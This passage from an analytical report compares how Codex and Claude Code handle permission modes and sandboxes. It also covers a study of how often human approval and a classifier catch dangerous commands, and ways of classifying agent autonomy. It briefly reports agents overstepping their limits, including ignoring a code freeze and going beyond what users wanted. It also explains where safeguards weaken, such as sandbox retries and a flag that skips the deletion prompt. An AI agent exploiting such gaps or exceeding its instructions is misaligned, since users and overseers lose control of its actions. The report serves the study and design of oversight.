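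Administrators can close that route while keeping the menu. OpenAI turns Auto-review on internally and permits only the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, a restriction that employees cannot override (*Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, 2026). Because the restriction applies only to the sandbox mode, it rules out full access under every approval policy.

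## Claude Code: permission modes and a test of human approval

Claude Code divides its controls much as Codex does. A permission mode sets when the agent asks for approval, and a separate sandbox limits what its commands can reach. Anthropic has also used Claude Code to measure how often people refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve one. OpenAI's tests of its reviewing agent did not measure this.

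### The six modes

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a session runs in one of six modes, and the user can switch during the session.

| Mode | What Claude does without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | Claude asks the user |
| acceptEdits | Reads; edits files and runs common file commands in the working directory | Claude asks the user |
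| plan | Reads; explores with commands that a second model, the classifier, approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| auto | Anything the classifier lets through | The classifier blocks them, and Claude looks for another way |
| dontAsk | Reads; uses tools the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| bypassPermissions | Almost anything | A few, such as deleting the home directory, still bring up a prompt |

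Ranking Claude Code's six permission modes by how often the agent asks for approval would not show how much each one allows. Users see few or no prompts in either dontAsk or bypassPermissions, but dontAsk allows the least of the six and bypassPermissions the most. In dontAsk, the user reviews tools in advance by listing the permitted ones, and anything not on the list fails. Anthropic suggests this mode for automated test runs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt.

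Anthropic announced auto mode as the starting mode for its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, and it has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons only about those. Claude Code users change the reviewer by changing the mode, whereas Codex has a separate setting for who reviews.

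The classifier's default rules block actions that have wide effects or are hard to undo, such as production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, and the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. It also considers limits that the user states in conversation, so if a user types "don't push", it blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. No such check enforced Lemkin's code freeze. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so it can lose the instruction when Claude Code shortens a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode.

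### Where modes and limits mix

Anthropic's documentation explicitly separates the two factors. "Permission modes decide whether Claude asks before an action", while the sandbox and any outer isolation determine what the action can reach once it runs. Anthropic calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

The built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, by default those commands can change files only in the working directory and contact only approved sites, but they can read nearly everything on the computer. Claude's own file-editing tools and any connected tool servers run outside this sandbox. To put them behind the same boundary, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, virtual machine or similar wrapper.

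The modes still combine oversight with reach in several places. In acceptEdits mode, Claude can edit, move and delete files without asking inside the working directory and any others the user has added, but it has to ask elsewhere. These directories limit what the user has approved in advance, but not what a command can reach once the user approves it. They also have little to do with how easily the user can undo a change. Claude can delete a file inside them without approval even if the file holds a day's work that isn't backed up, so a user who relies on this mode needs version control or some other backup.

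Anthropic advises people to use bypassPermissions only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access. The mode removes oversight, and isolation would limit the damage the agent can do, but Claude Code does not require a container. It shows a warning the first time, and on Linux and macOS it will not start in this mode from an administrator account unless it detects a sandbox. Otherwise, a developer can turn the mode on with a single flag on an ordinary laptop. The possible damage therefore depends on where the agent runs, as it does with full access in Codex.

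Of the sandbox's two settings, "regular permissions" keeps the usual prompts and "auto-allow" drops them for commands that run inside the sandbox. Manual mode is meant for reviewing every action, but with auto-allow on, a user in that mode gets no prompt when a sandboxed shell command rewrites a project file. Claude would still have to ask before making the same change with its editing tool. Someone who knew only the mode's name would therefore overestimate how much the user reviews.

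Other combinations weaken containment. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. The user must normally approve the retry, but in bypassPermissions mode it runs without a prompt unless the user has turned such retries off. Removing the prompts can thus also remove the sandbox's limits. Plan mode is also weaker in a terminal session where the user has made bypassPermissions available. Claude still has instructions to plan without editing, but Claude Code no longer blocks an edit that it attempts, so the restriction is only an instruction, like Lemkin's directives.

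Claude Code also has a rule based only on possible damage. No mode automatically approves a command that would delete the home directory, the working directory or another critical location. In auto mode and bypassPermissions, Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers the terminal prompt within two minutes. Users can remove this prompt from bypassPermissions by setting a variable whose name includes "even more dangerously skip permissions".

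### One dangerous prompt in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

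The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the classifier and a tester had both needed to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If their failures had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have refused about 16, or 13.6%. The count is small, but it suggests that some commands looked harmless to both, in which case a second reviewer stops fewer extra commands than its own catch rate implies.

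Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor timed the swap at random, so testers who saw the command late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early.

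Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts might have kept the rejection rate at about 17%, but would not have made these testers good reviewers.

### How much harm approval prevents

In the expected-harm formula, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions leaves 86.4% of the expected harm. Suppose an agent with no controls would cause $100 of expected harm per task, and containment cuts the loss from any harmful action by 90%.

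| Controls | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|
| None | $100.00 |
| A person who catches 13.6% | $86.40 |
| A person who catches 5% | $95.00 |
| A classifier that catches 89% | $11.00 |
| Containment alone | $10.00 |
| Containment and a person who catches 13.6% | $8.64 |
| Containment and the classifier | $1.10 |

Containment saves $90 and the person saves $13.60. The person would have to catch 90% of harmful actions to match containment. The classifier nearly matches it, so the table doesn't show that containment always beats review. The person's approval saves so little because of the low catch rate, which users can't learn from the label "asks before acting".

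The tenfold reduction is an assumption, and a real sandbox's effect depends on the type of harm. Claude Code's sandbox might reduce the loss from a stray deletion by much more than tenfold, since commands cannot write outside the project. It might not reduce the loss from a leak at all if a command can read private files and contact an approved site that accepts uploads. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain so broad that approving it creates such a path. Anthropic also reports a single catch rate, which does not show whether its testers caught large and small harms equally often.

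### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. It takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. OpenAI's reviewing agent also approved 99% of the requests in its snapshot, and boredom is not a plausible explanation there. An approval rate is informative only if we know how many of the requests should have been refused, and testers can know this by planting a dangerous command.

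A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They are evidently willing to say no when a request is about work they care about. But plans appear less often than command prompts and are written in ordinary language, and users may reject one because they want a different design, not because they think it is unsafe. The contrast suggests that people engage more with plans, but it does not show that they would catch a dangerous step in one.

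A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, which skips the permission prompts. Anthropic does not report how many of those run in a container, so it is unclear how many lack both review and containment. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule letting shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules for general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad, at another 43%. A session in Manual mode can therefore run its riskiest commands without review. Auto mode suspends these broad rules so that the commands go through the classifier, and restores them when the user leaves the mode.

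*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, so no review took place. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but lets any code inside that file run. Reading such a prompt more carefully would not have helped much, because it didn't show the dangerous code.

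### How far the test can be trusted

Anthropic had an interest in the classifier doing well, since it was testing its own product and published the result in the article that announced auto mode as the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to be chance, but the choice of commands and setting could have widened it. Anthropic does not list the dangerous commands, and the test would have favoured the classifier if they resembled its block list.

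The testers also had little to lose. People working on their own projects know which folder holds irreplaceable work and would suffer if it disappeared. Paid testers in an artificial environment may reasonably assume that nothing there matters, and may just want to finish. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to know which effect was larger, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate for developers at work.

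The study reports how many dangerous commands were stopped but not how many harmless ones were refused, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Some of the 52 cases were actions that employees had refused, so a person had caught what the classifier might miss. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that even in the newer result, 11% of dangerous actions get through.

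Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Harmful actions of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions. About 6 of the flagged manual sessions and 7 of the flagged auto-mode sessions would then be seriously harmful, so auto mode would have more such sessions despite its lower percentage. This happens whenever auto mode's flagging rate is more than about 2.6 times the manual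 rate. Users also chose their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work. The comparison is compatible with auto mode being safer, but it cannot establish that by itself.

Despite the headline numbers, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. In both cases, Anthropic assumes a much better reviewer than the average tester in its study.

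### Independent evidence

The catch rate was much higher in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of these unrequested actions. The refusal rate ranged from 12% for a call to the airport to 79% for a public post saying that the user was travelling.

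Yan's participants faced only 18 prompts, written in plain language, in a session of about 11 minutes. Some of the extra actions were also arguably helpful, so approving one was not always a mistake. Because of these differences, the results can't be compared directly with those of Anthropic's testers. But both groups would be on the same rung of a permission ladder, since both approve each action, even though one stopped more than four times as large a share of the unwanted actions. The presence of a reviewer is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a system has. The studies do not show that people cannot review well or that a classifier should always replace them.

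Yan's other two groups show that fewer prompts do not guarantee closer attention. In one, a model approved 8 routine actions and passed the remaining 10 actions to the user, including all 7 that overstepped. Participants still approved 46% of those 7, slightly more than the 40% in the group that saw every action. In the other group, participants wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They mostly chose "ask", and when the assistant asked about an overstepping action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control.

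*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight that help describe this gap: perceived (how careful people think they were), behavioural (the checks they made) and effective (whether they found and fixed the fault). Effective oversight corresponds to the catch rate. In the paper's laboratory study, 36 people with basic or better Python skills used an agent to write short programs, some of which contained a hidden defect that passed the supplied tests. The participants reviewed finished code rather than permission requests, and they did better than Anthropic's testers, fixing the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

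The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Seeing a visible failure also seemed to make them more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, so the finding should be replicated before anyone designs a product around it.

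Developers describe their everyday review as slightly more careful than Anthropic's test suggests. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people cannot easily report what they failed to notice. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they may catch a larger share of the worst actions than their overall habits suggest.

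The same survey found that containment changes how people review. Of the practitioners who answered, 82.2% were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment, and some interviewees said they paid less attention there. By the expected-harm formula this is sensible, since a missed mistake does less harm. It becomes dangerous if the sandbox is weaker than the user believes, because mistakes missed in the relaxed review can then do more harm than the user expected.

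Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that those who read their agents' code carefully were not reliably more careful when approving actions. Among developers who carefully read most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way, even after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

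These are self-reports from volunteers, and the associations do not establish causation. They still bear on the argument that a single ladder will direct human attention to where damage would be worst. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did for six of seven types of action. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to examine requests less closely, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with more safeguards. An organisation therefore cannot assume that developers who have stopped reading the prompts have set up a sandbox instead.

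## Autonomy ladders and an autonomy-by-agency grid

Codex and Claude Code leave most permission choices to whoever starts a session. An organisation that runs many agents usually also classifies each one in writing, so that engineers, lawyers and risk staff can agree on what it may do before anyone deploys it. Two frameworks from 2026 classify agents in different ways. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written at ExxonMobil, describes a five-rung ladder. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) proposes a grid for public bodies and other regulated organisations that crosses five levels of autonomy with five levels of agency.

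### Five roles for the user

Both frameworks respond to the five levels that Feng and colleagues published in 2025, which classify an agent by what its user does.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and expertise while the agent leads |
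| L4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate every level with the same agent, which researches the economic impact of generative AI. Its model, tools and computer stay the same throughout. At L3 it might ask the user what the report needs to cover, at L4 it picks a format and waits for approval, and at L5 it just delivers the report. We therefore can't infer much about possible damage from the level alone.

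### The ExxonMobil ladder

Zheng and colleagues argue that earlier schemes often confused what an agent can do with what an organisation should let it do. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job but still need approval first. Reviewers therefore start by rating a system's capability from C1 to C5. This rating sets the highest rung the system can occupy, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. Reviewers then choose a rung at which the risk is acceptable. A system that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign.

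| Rung | Human role | Task scope | What happens when the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Calls the agent for each task | One local task | The person who called it corrects the error |
| A2, "instructions on" | Gives instructions and acts on the advice | Decision support | Bad advice may lead to a bad decision |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | A workflow | Approval, reversibility or another safeguard limits the harm |
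| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits in advance | A system | The action may be irreversible |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | The organisation | Nobody routinely reverses the action |

This separates permission from capability but still puts oversight and possible damage on one scale. The human role, the size of the task and the chance of undoing a mistake change together from rung to rung.

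A3 shows the difficulty most clearly, because an agent can qualify through human approval, reversible actions or some other safeguard. An agent that waits for a manager's approval before each irreversible payment could be A3, and so could one that edits files under version control without asking. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether the agent relies on an attentive person or a working undo.

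A separate problem is that the capability cap keeps a C2 system that predicts equipment failures at or below A2, where agents respond only to people's instructions. It would need a higher rung to run continuously by itself, however little harm it could do. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, think a fairly weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

### ExxonMobil's data engineering agent

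Zheng and colleagues apply the ladder to a system that repairs gaps in drilling data. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent calls one sub-agent to locate the gap, another to search the job logs for the cause, and a third to start a job that fills in the missing data. Each sub-agent rates C3, but the whole system rates C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates them.

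ExxonMobil could therefore have deployed the system at A4 but chose A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on it or lower data quality without anyone noticing. At A3, a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues give three other reasons for A3: staff can check the output against known data, each sub-agent reasons in only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. The last reason is in tension with their warning about unnoticed damage, because a team must notice damage before it can reverse it.

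ExxonMobil considered oversight, reach and undo separately, then recorded a single level. If the undo function later stopped working, the system could still qualify as A3 through human approval, even though a main reason for choosing A3 was gone. Someone who saw only the label would have no reason to revisit the decision.

Zheng and colleagues say A2 would also have worked, with the agent recommending repairs and people carrying them out. Moving down to A2 adds human control but also removes the agent's ability to act. A smaller change, letting the agent run repairs only after a person approves each one, would leave it at A3.

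They also describe an assistant for oil-field engineers, which rates C3 but operates at A2. Nobody can independently check its conclusions, and a sizing mistake is very hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. Reversibility counted heavily in both decisions. Zheng and colleagues report no incident or error rates for either system, so the examples show that staff can use the framework but not that it prevents harm.

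### The same three agents on both schemes

On Safin and Balta's grid, the autonomy levels follow Feng and colleagues with small changes. The agency levels are their own.

| Agency level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| L1 | Work with text that a person supplies |
| L2 | Use safe local tools, with no access to outside systems |
| L3 | Read outside sources but not change them |
| L4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft |
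| L5 | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final filing |

Three of their examples make a good test. A monitor continuously reads new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. A records tool updates an official database or sends a formal notice, but only when an official triggers it. A filing agent completes a whole procurement process and writes to official records at every step, while a person watches and can intervene but doesn't approve any of the steps.

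Zheng and colleagues do not classify these agents, so the last three columns below apply their definitions one at a time.

| Agent | Grid: autonomy, agency | Rung by human role | Rung by task scope | Rung by reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | L5, L3 | A4 or A5 | A2 | A2 |
| Records tool | L1, L5 | A1 | A1 | A4 or A5 |
| Filing agent | L5, L5 | A4 or A5 | A4 or A5 | A4 or A5 |

The ladder handles the filing agent well because all the agent's features fit the top of the ladder. The monitor is harder to place. Nobody directs its steps, which suggests A4 or A5, but it only provides information, which suggests A2. The records tool acts only on command, as at A1. But A1 is based on the assumption that the person who gave the command can fix any mistake, and nobody can recall a formal notice. A reviewer could also place the tool at A3 because a person approves each action.

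A reviewer who ranks by human role would place the records tool below the monitor, while one who ranks by reversibility would place it above. The grid leaves the two unranked, because the monitor has more autonomy and the records tool has more agency. The filing agent ranks above both, since it is at least as high as each of them on both factors and higher on one.

Some of the tool calls that Anthropic scored for risk and autonomy had uneven profiles like these, but only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Agents like the records tool may therefore account for a small share of activity, though their mistakes would be among the hardest to repair.

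### Counting the trade-offs

The grid has 25 cells and the ladder has five rungs, so at least one rung must cover five or more cells. The 25 cells form 300 pairs (25 × 24 ÷ 2), and the two factors can rank 200 of them. In the other 100, one cell is higher on autonomy and the other is higher on agency, so the factors alone don't determine which ranks higher.

The grid has ten pairs of autonomy levels and ten pairs of agency levels, which together define 100 rectangles. The four corner cells of each rectangle form two diagonal pairs. In one pair, one cell is higher on both autonomy and agency, while in the other pair, one cell has more autonomy and the other has more agency.

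| Type of pair | Number | Can both factors together rank it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same level on one factor, different on the other | 100 | Yes |
| One cell higher on both factors | 100 | Yes |
| One cell higher on autonomy, the other on agency | 100 | No, it needs a trade-off |

For each of those 100 trade-offs, a ladder has to rank one cell above the other or put both on the same rung. Many of these rankings may be sensible. The count also treats all cells alike, although some combinations are far more common than others.

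One cautious solution is to place each agent on the rung set by its worse factor. All three agents then land on the top rung, as does any other agent in the nine of 25 cells where either factor is at L5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a similar rule. It scores twelve factors from 1 to 3, including system reach, blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity. A score of 3 on any factor, or autonomy at L5, puts an agent in the high-risk tier.

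Their rule prevents an average from hiding a serious risk, but it also puts very different agents in the same tier. Liu and colleagues classify seven types of agent as examples, rating four as high risk, three as medium and none as low. A tool that uses regulated data to advise a doctor shares the top tier with a self-driving vehicle, even though the doctor makes every decision. The individual scores still show why each agent is there, so an organisation that keeps them can choose different safeguards for the two.

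### Permission as a set of allowed cells

Permitting an agent is a yes-or-no decision, so an organisation only has to list the cells it allows, not rank them all. The following policy is an invented example.

| Agency | Highest autonomy allowed | Cells allowed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3: no changes to outside systems | L5 | 15 |
| L4: changes that are cheap to undo | L4 | 4 |
| L5: changes that are costly to undo | L1 | 1 |

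This policy allows 20 of the 25 cells. It permits the monitor and the records tool but prohibits the filing agent, without anyone having to decide whether the monitor is riskier than the records tool.

A ladder could give the same answers if someone designed its rungs around this one policy, but two departments with different policies may not be able to share it. Suppose a policy team allows unsupervised read-only agents but lets no agent change official records. A registry lets clerks use the records tool but lets no agent read its files unsupervised. If the monitor sits below the records tool, the registry cannot permit the tool without also permitting the monitor. If the order is reversed, the policy team cannot permit the monitor without also permitting the tool. If the two share a rung, neither department can permit one without the other.

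A five-rung ladder offers only six cut-offs, from allowing nothing to allowing everything. On the grid, it is reasonable to require any policy that allows a cell to also allow every cell with no more autonomy and no more agency. Even with that restriction, the grid offers 252 possible policies, and an organisation may well need one that the six cut-offs leave out.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) applies the same idea in software. The system refuses any consequential action that is not explicitly permitted. One grant of authority counts as smaller than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect, so some grants cannot be ranked. If a market crisis made an earlier safety evaluation irrelevant, the system could limit losses by cutting a trading agent's position limits, add oversight by requiring human approval, or remove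 the agent's ability to trade by restricting it to recommendations. Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker, which shows that software can enforce such rules but not that they reduce losses in real markets.

Some decisions do need a ranking. An audit team with time to inspect only three agents this month has to choose which three, and a list of allowed grid cells won't help.

### Less review calls for less reach

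Safin and Balta themselves raise an objection to treating autonomy and agency as independent. As autonomy increases, people have fewer chances to correct mistakes, so the agent should have only as much agency as it can handle reliably. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes how limits on agency can allow more autonomy, arguing that Codex's sandbox made its "full-auto" mode possible.

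This is a good reason to consider autonomy and agency together, but it does not support a ladder on which both rise. If agents that get less review should have less reach, the sensible combinations range from high autonomy with low agency to low autonomy with high agency. ExxonMobil's ladder instead runs from low levels of both to high levels of both.

The mismatch is even clearer in AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which defines agency and autonomy separately and notes that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. Yet its four scopes raise them together, from no agency or autonomy to full agency and autonomy. A calendar agent in Scope 1 only suggests meeting times. In Scope 2 it sends invitations after approval, in Scope 3 it books the meeting without asking, and in Scope 4 it decides that a meeting is needed. An agent that starts itself but can only read has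 no obvious place in these scopes. AWS attaches stronger controls to the higher scopes, so the ladder works as a guide for agents whose agency and autonomy rise together.

Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, criticises AWS for this and proposes a three-by-three grid of read and write access against independence. But Huang multiplies the two levels into a single risk score, which recreates the problem. Huang judges a read-only fraud monitor that works alone to be less risky than an agent that needs human approval to write, yet the monitor scores 3 (1 × 3) and the writing agent scores 2 (2 × 1).

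Safin and Balta's own answer is a set of six tactics for moving an agent to a more suitable cell.

| Tactic | How it works | Factor it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The workflow always pauses at a chosen step for a person | Lowers autonomy |
| Escalation | The agent hands a case to a person when it is unsure | Lowers autonomy |
| Delegation | Another agent takes over a step that a person used to do | Raises autonomy |
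| Tool provisioning | The developer adds or removes a tool | Raises or lowers agency |
| Tool fencing | The tool itself rejects certain targets or values | Lowers agency |
| Write staging | Changes go into a draft before they become official | Lowers agency |

They describe using five of the six in a public body's system that sorts incoming documents, summarises them and emails them to the right department. The developers blocked write operations that the task did not need. At first a person could check each document before it went out, but the developers removed that checkpoint as the classifier improved. The system now sends documents by itself and escalates only low-confidence cases to a person. Escalation is weaker than a checkpoint because it depends on the system's own estimate of its confidence, so a mistake made with high confidence goes out unchecked.

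Safin and Balta draw curves to suggest which configurations are equally viable, but they say the curves assume "no formal relationship", and they do not measure where the sensible combinations end. A stronger model might also make a combination acceptable that was too risky before. An organisation using a grid can then allow that cell without redefining any of the levels.

### Whether ladders are easier to apply

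Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil defend a short ladder because lawyers, risk staff and engineers all have to use it, and they may misapply or ignore anything too complicated. This is plausible, but the researchers have not yet tested it, and they leave how judgments vary to future work.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) shows that people can apply a five-level autonomy scale consistently. Three raters sorted developers' written answers about AI autonomy into the five levels, with an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the scale measured only autonomy, and the raters classified opinions rather than deployed systems, so the result gives little reason to expect the same agreement on a rung that combines three features. It may even support using separate scales that each measure one feature.

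Separate scales do give reviewers more chances to disagree. If two reviewers agree 90% of the time on each of two factors, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will put an agent in the same cell only 81% of the time. With twelve factors, full agreement would be rarer still. Liu and colleagues admit that users may interpret their factors differently, and one of their examples is open to dispute. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments but give them a 1 for "action authority", the score they reserve for agents that only read or advise. A 3, the score for full authority over transactions, would have moved these agents from medium to high risk.

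The levels of a simple scale can also change meaning between papers. Feng and colleagues define an L5 agent as one whose user has only an off-switch. Safin and Balta's L5 also lets a person intervene, so their filing agent would not count as L5 under Feng and colleagues' definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, uses Feng and colleagues' scale and separately records which actions require approval, which is useful because two L4 agents can ask for approval of quite different things.

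### Ladders that assign review by impact

A ladder can also determine how much review an action gets, as in the three tiers of AWS's guidance on human oversight. Low-risk, reversible actions are "autonomous". Medium-risk actions are "notify", so they go ahead and an operator is told. High-risk or irreversible actions are "approve" and wait for a person. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so that the agent cannot skip a review.

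These tiers handle the three agents sensibly. The monitor could usually read autonomously. The records tool would need approval for its changes, which the official's command might already provide. The filing agent would also need approval before each irreversible filing, so it could no longer run unsupervised. Review increases with possible damage, as Safin and Balta recommend.

The weakness is that the tier's name doesn't show why an action belongs there. An action might need approval because it is irreversible or because it affects a million people. If developers later add a reliable undo, they can relax the rule for the irreversible action, but perhaps not for the one that affects a million people. AWS can keep the tier's advantage by recording impact and reversibility next to it, much as Codex has a short menu on top of separate settings.

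AWS also blurs its own distinction when it uses the coding tool Kiro as an example. Kiro's supervised mode requires review of every action and its autopilot mode grants full autonomy, however much damage an action could do. The same guidance warns against applying the same level of oversight regardless of risk.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out a more explicit rule for security work. Five criteria determine the highest autonomy an action may have: how severe a mistake would be, whether people can undo it, how urgent the decision is, whether an attacker could influence it, and whether an independent check exists. Searching for software flaws in an isolated test system can be fully autonomous, while attacking a live system requires approval each time. An agent may disconnect a production computer without approval only within preset limits and only if the team has tested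 automatic restoration.

Writing the rule down makes its mistakes easier to find. Ghanem describes the second-highest level as covering only reversible actions with limited consequences, but the table of conditions also allows an urgent action that an independent tool can verify, even if it can't be undone. An organisation would need to fix that before adopting the rule, but could do so without renaming the levels.

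*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly matches human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A good record is evidence that the agent is less likely to take a harmful action, but it doesn't reduce the damage such an action could do.

### Reach and undo on one scale

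The grid separates autonomy from agency, but its agency scale combines two factors. Levels L1 to L4 mostly describe what an agent can reach and change, while L4 and L5 differ in how hard a change is to undo. Safin and Balta's write staging shows that these factors can vary separately, because a draft stage makes an agent's changes easier to discard even when the agent writes to the same system with the same tool.

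Combining them produces some odd rankings. An agent that can edit one field on a draft form is at L4, above an L3 agent that can read every patient's medical history. The edit is easy to correct, but nobody can make a leaked medical history private again. The scale also doesn't measure the size of an action, so a $10 payment and a $10 million payment are both L5 if they are equally hard to reverse.

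Safin and Balta run into this difficulty themselves. They rate the document sorter's emails as L4, the reversible level, partly because the recipients can correct mistakes. A recipient can forward a misdirected document to the right department, but if the document contains personal data, the recipient cannot undo the disclosure. In their other example, an agent converts the conditions of public funding programmes into software rules. They also rate its changes as L4, but later refer to "the risk of irreversible rule generation".

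The same overlap can occur between damage and oversight. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores impact and autonomy separately, but its example of the highest impact is an agent that writes directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. Adding a reviewer could therefore lower both scores, even if the agent's reach stayed the same.

Splitting agency into reach and reversibility would fix some of this, and a profile for financial firms, covered in a later section, uses four axes. But each new factor makes combinations harder to rank. A third factor with five levels turns 25 cells into 125, which form 7,750 pairs. In 3,250 of those pairs, one cell is at least as high as the other on every factor, so the order is clear. The other 4,500, or 58%, need a trade-off, up from a third with two factors. An organisation that only grants permissions needs a list of allowed combinations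 rather than a ranking, but someone still has to set the limits across 125 cells.

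## Risk matrices and the ranking errors they produce

ExxonMobil's reviewers weighed several features of an agent and recorded one rung. Safety engineers have long done something similar with hazards, using a risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood rating and a severity rating into one colour or level. Critics have worked out when such a table ranks hazards wrongly, and some of the same errors can occur with agents.

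### From two ratings to one colour

The user of a risk matrix rates how likely a hazard is and how bad it would be, then looks up the cell where the two ratings meet. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from the US military standard MIL-STD-882C. In the version below, rows are severity ratings and columns are likelihood ratings.

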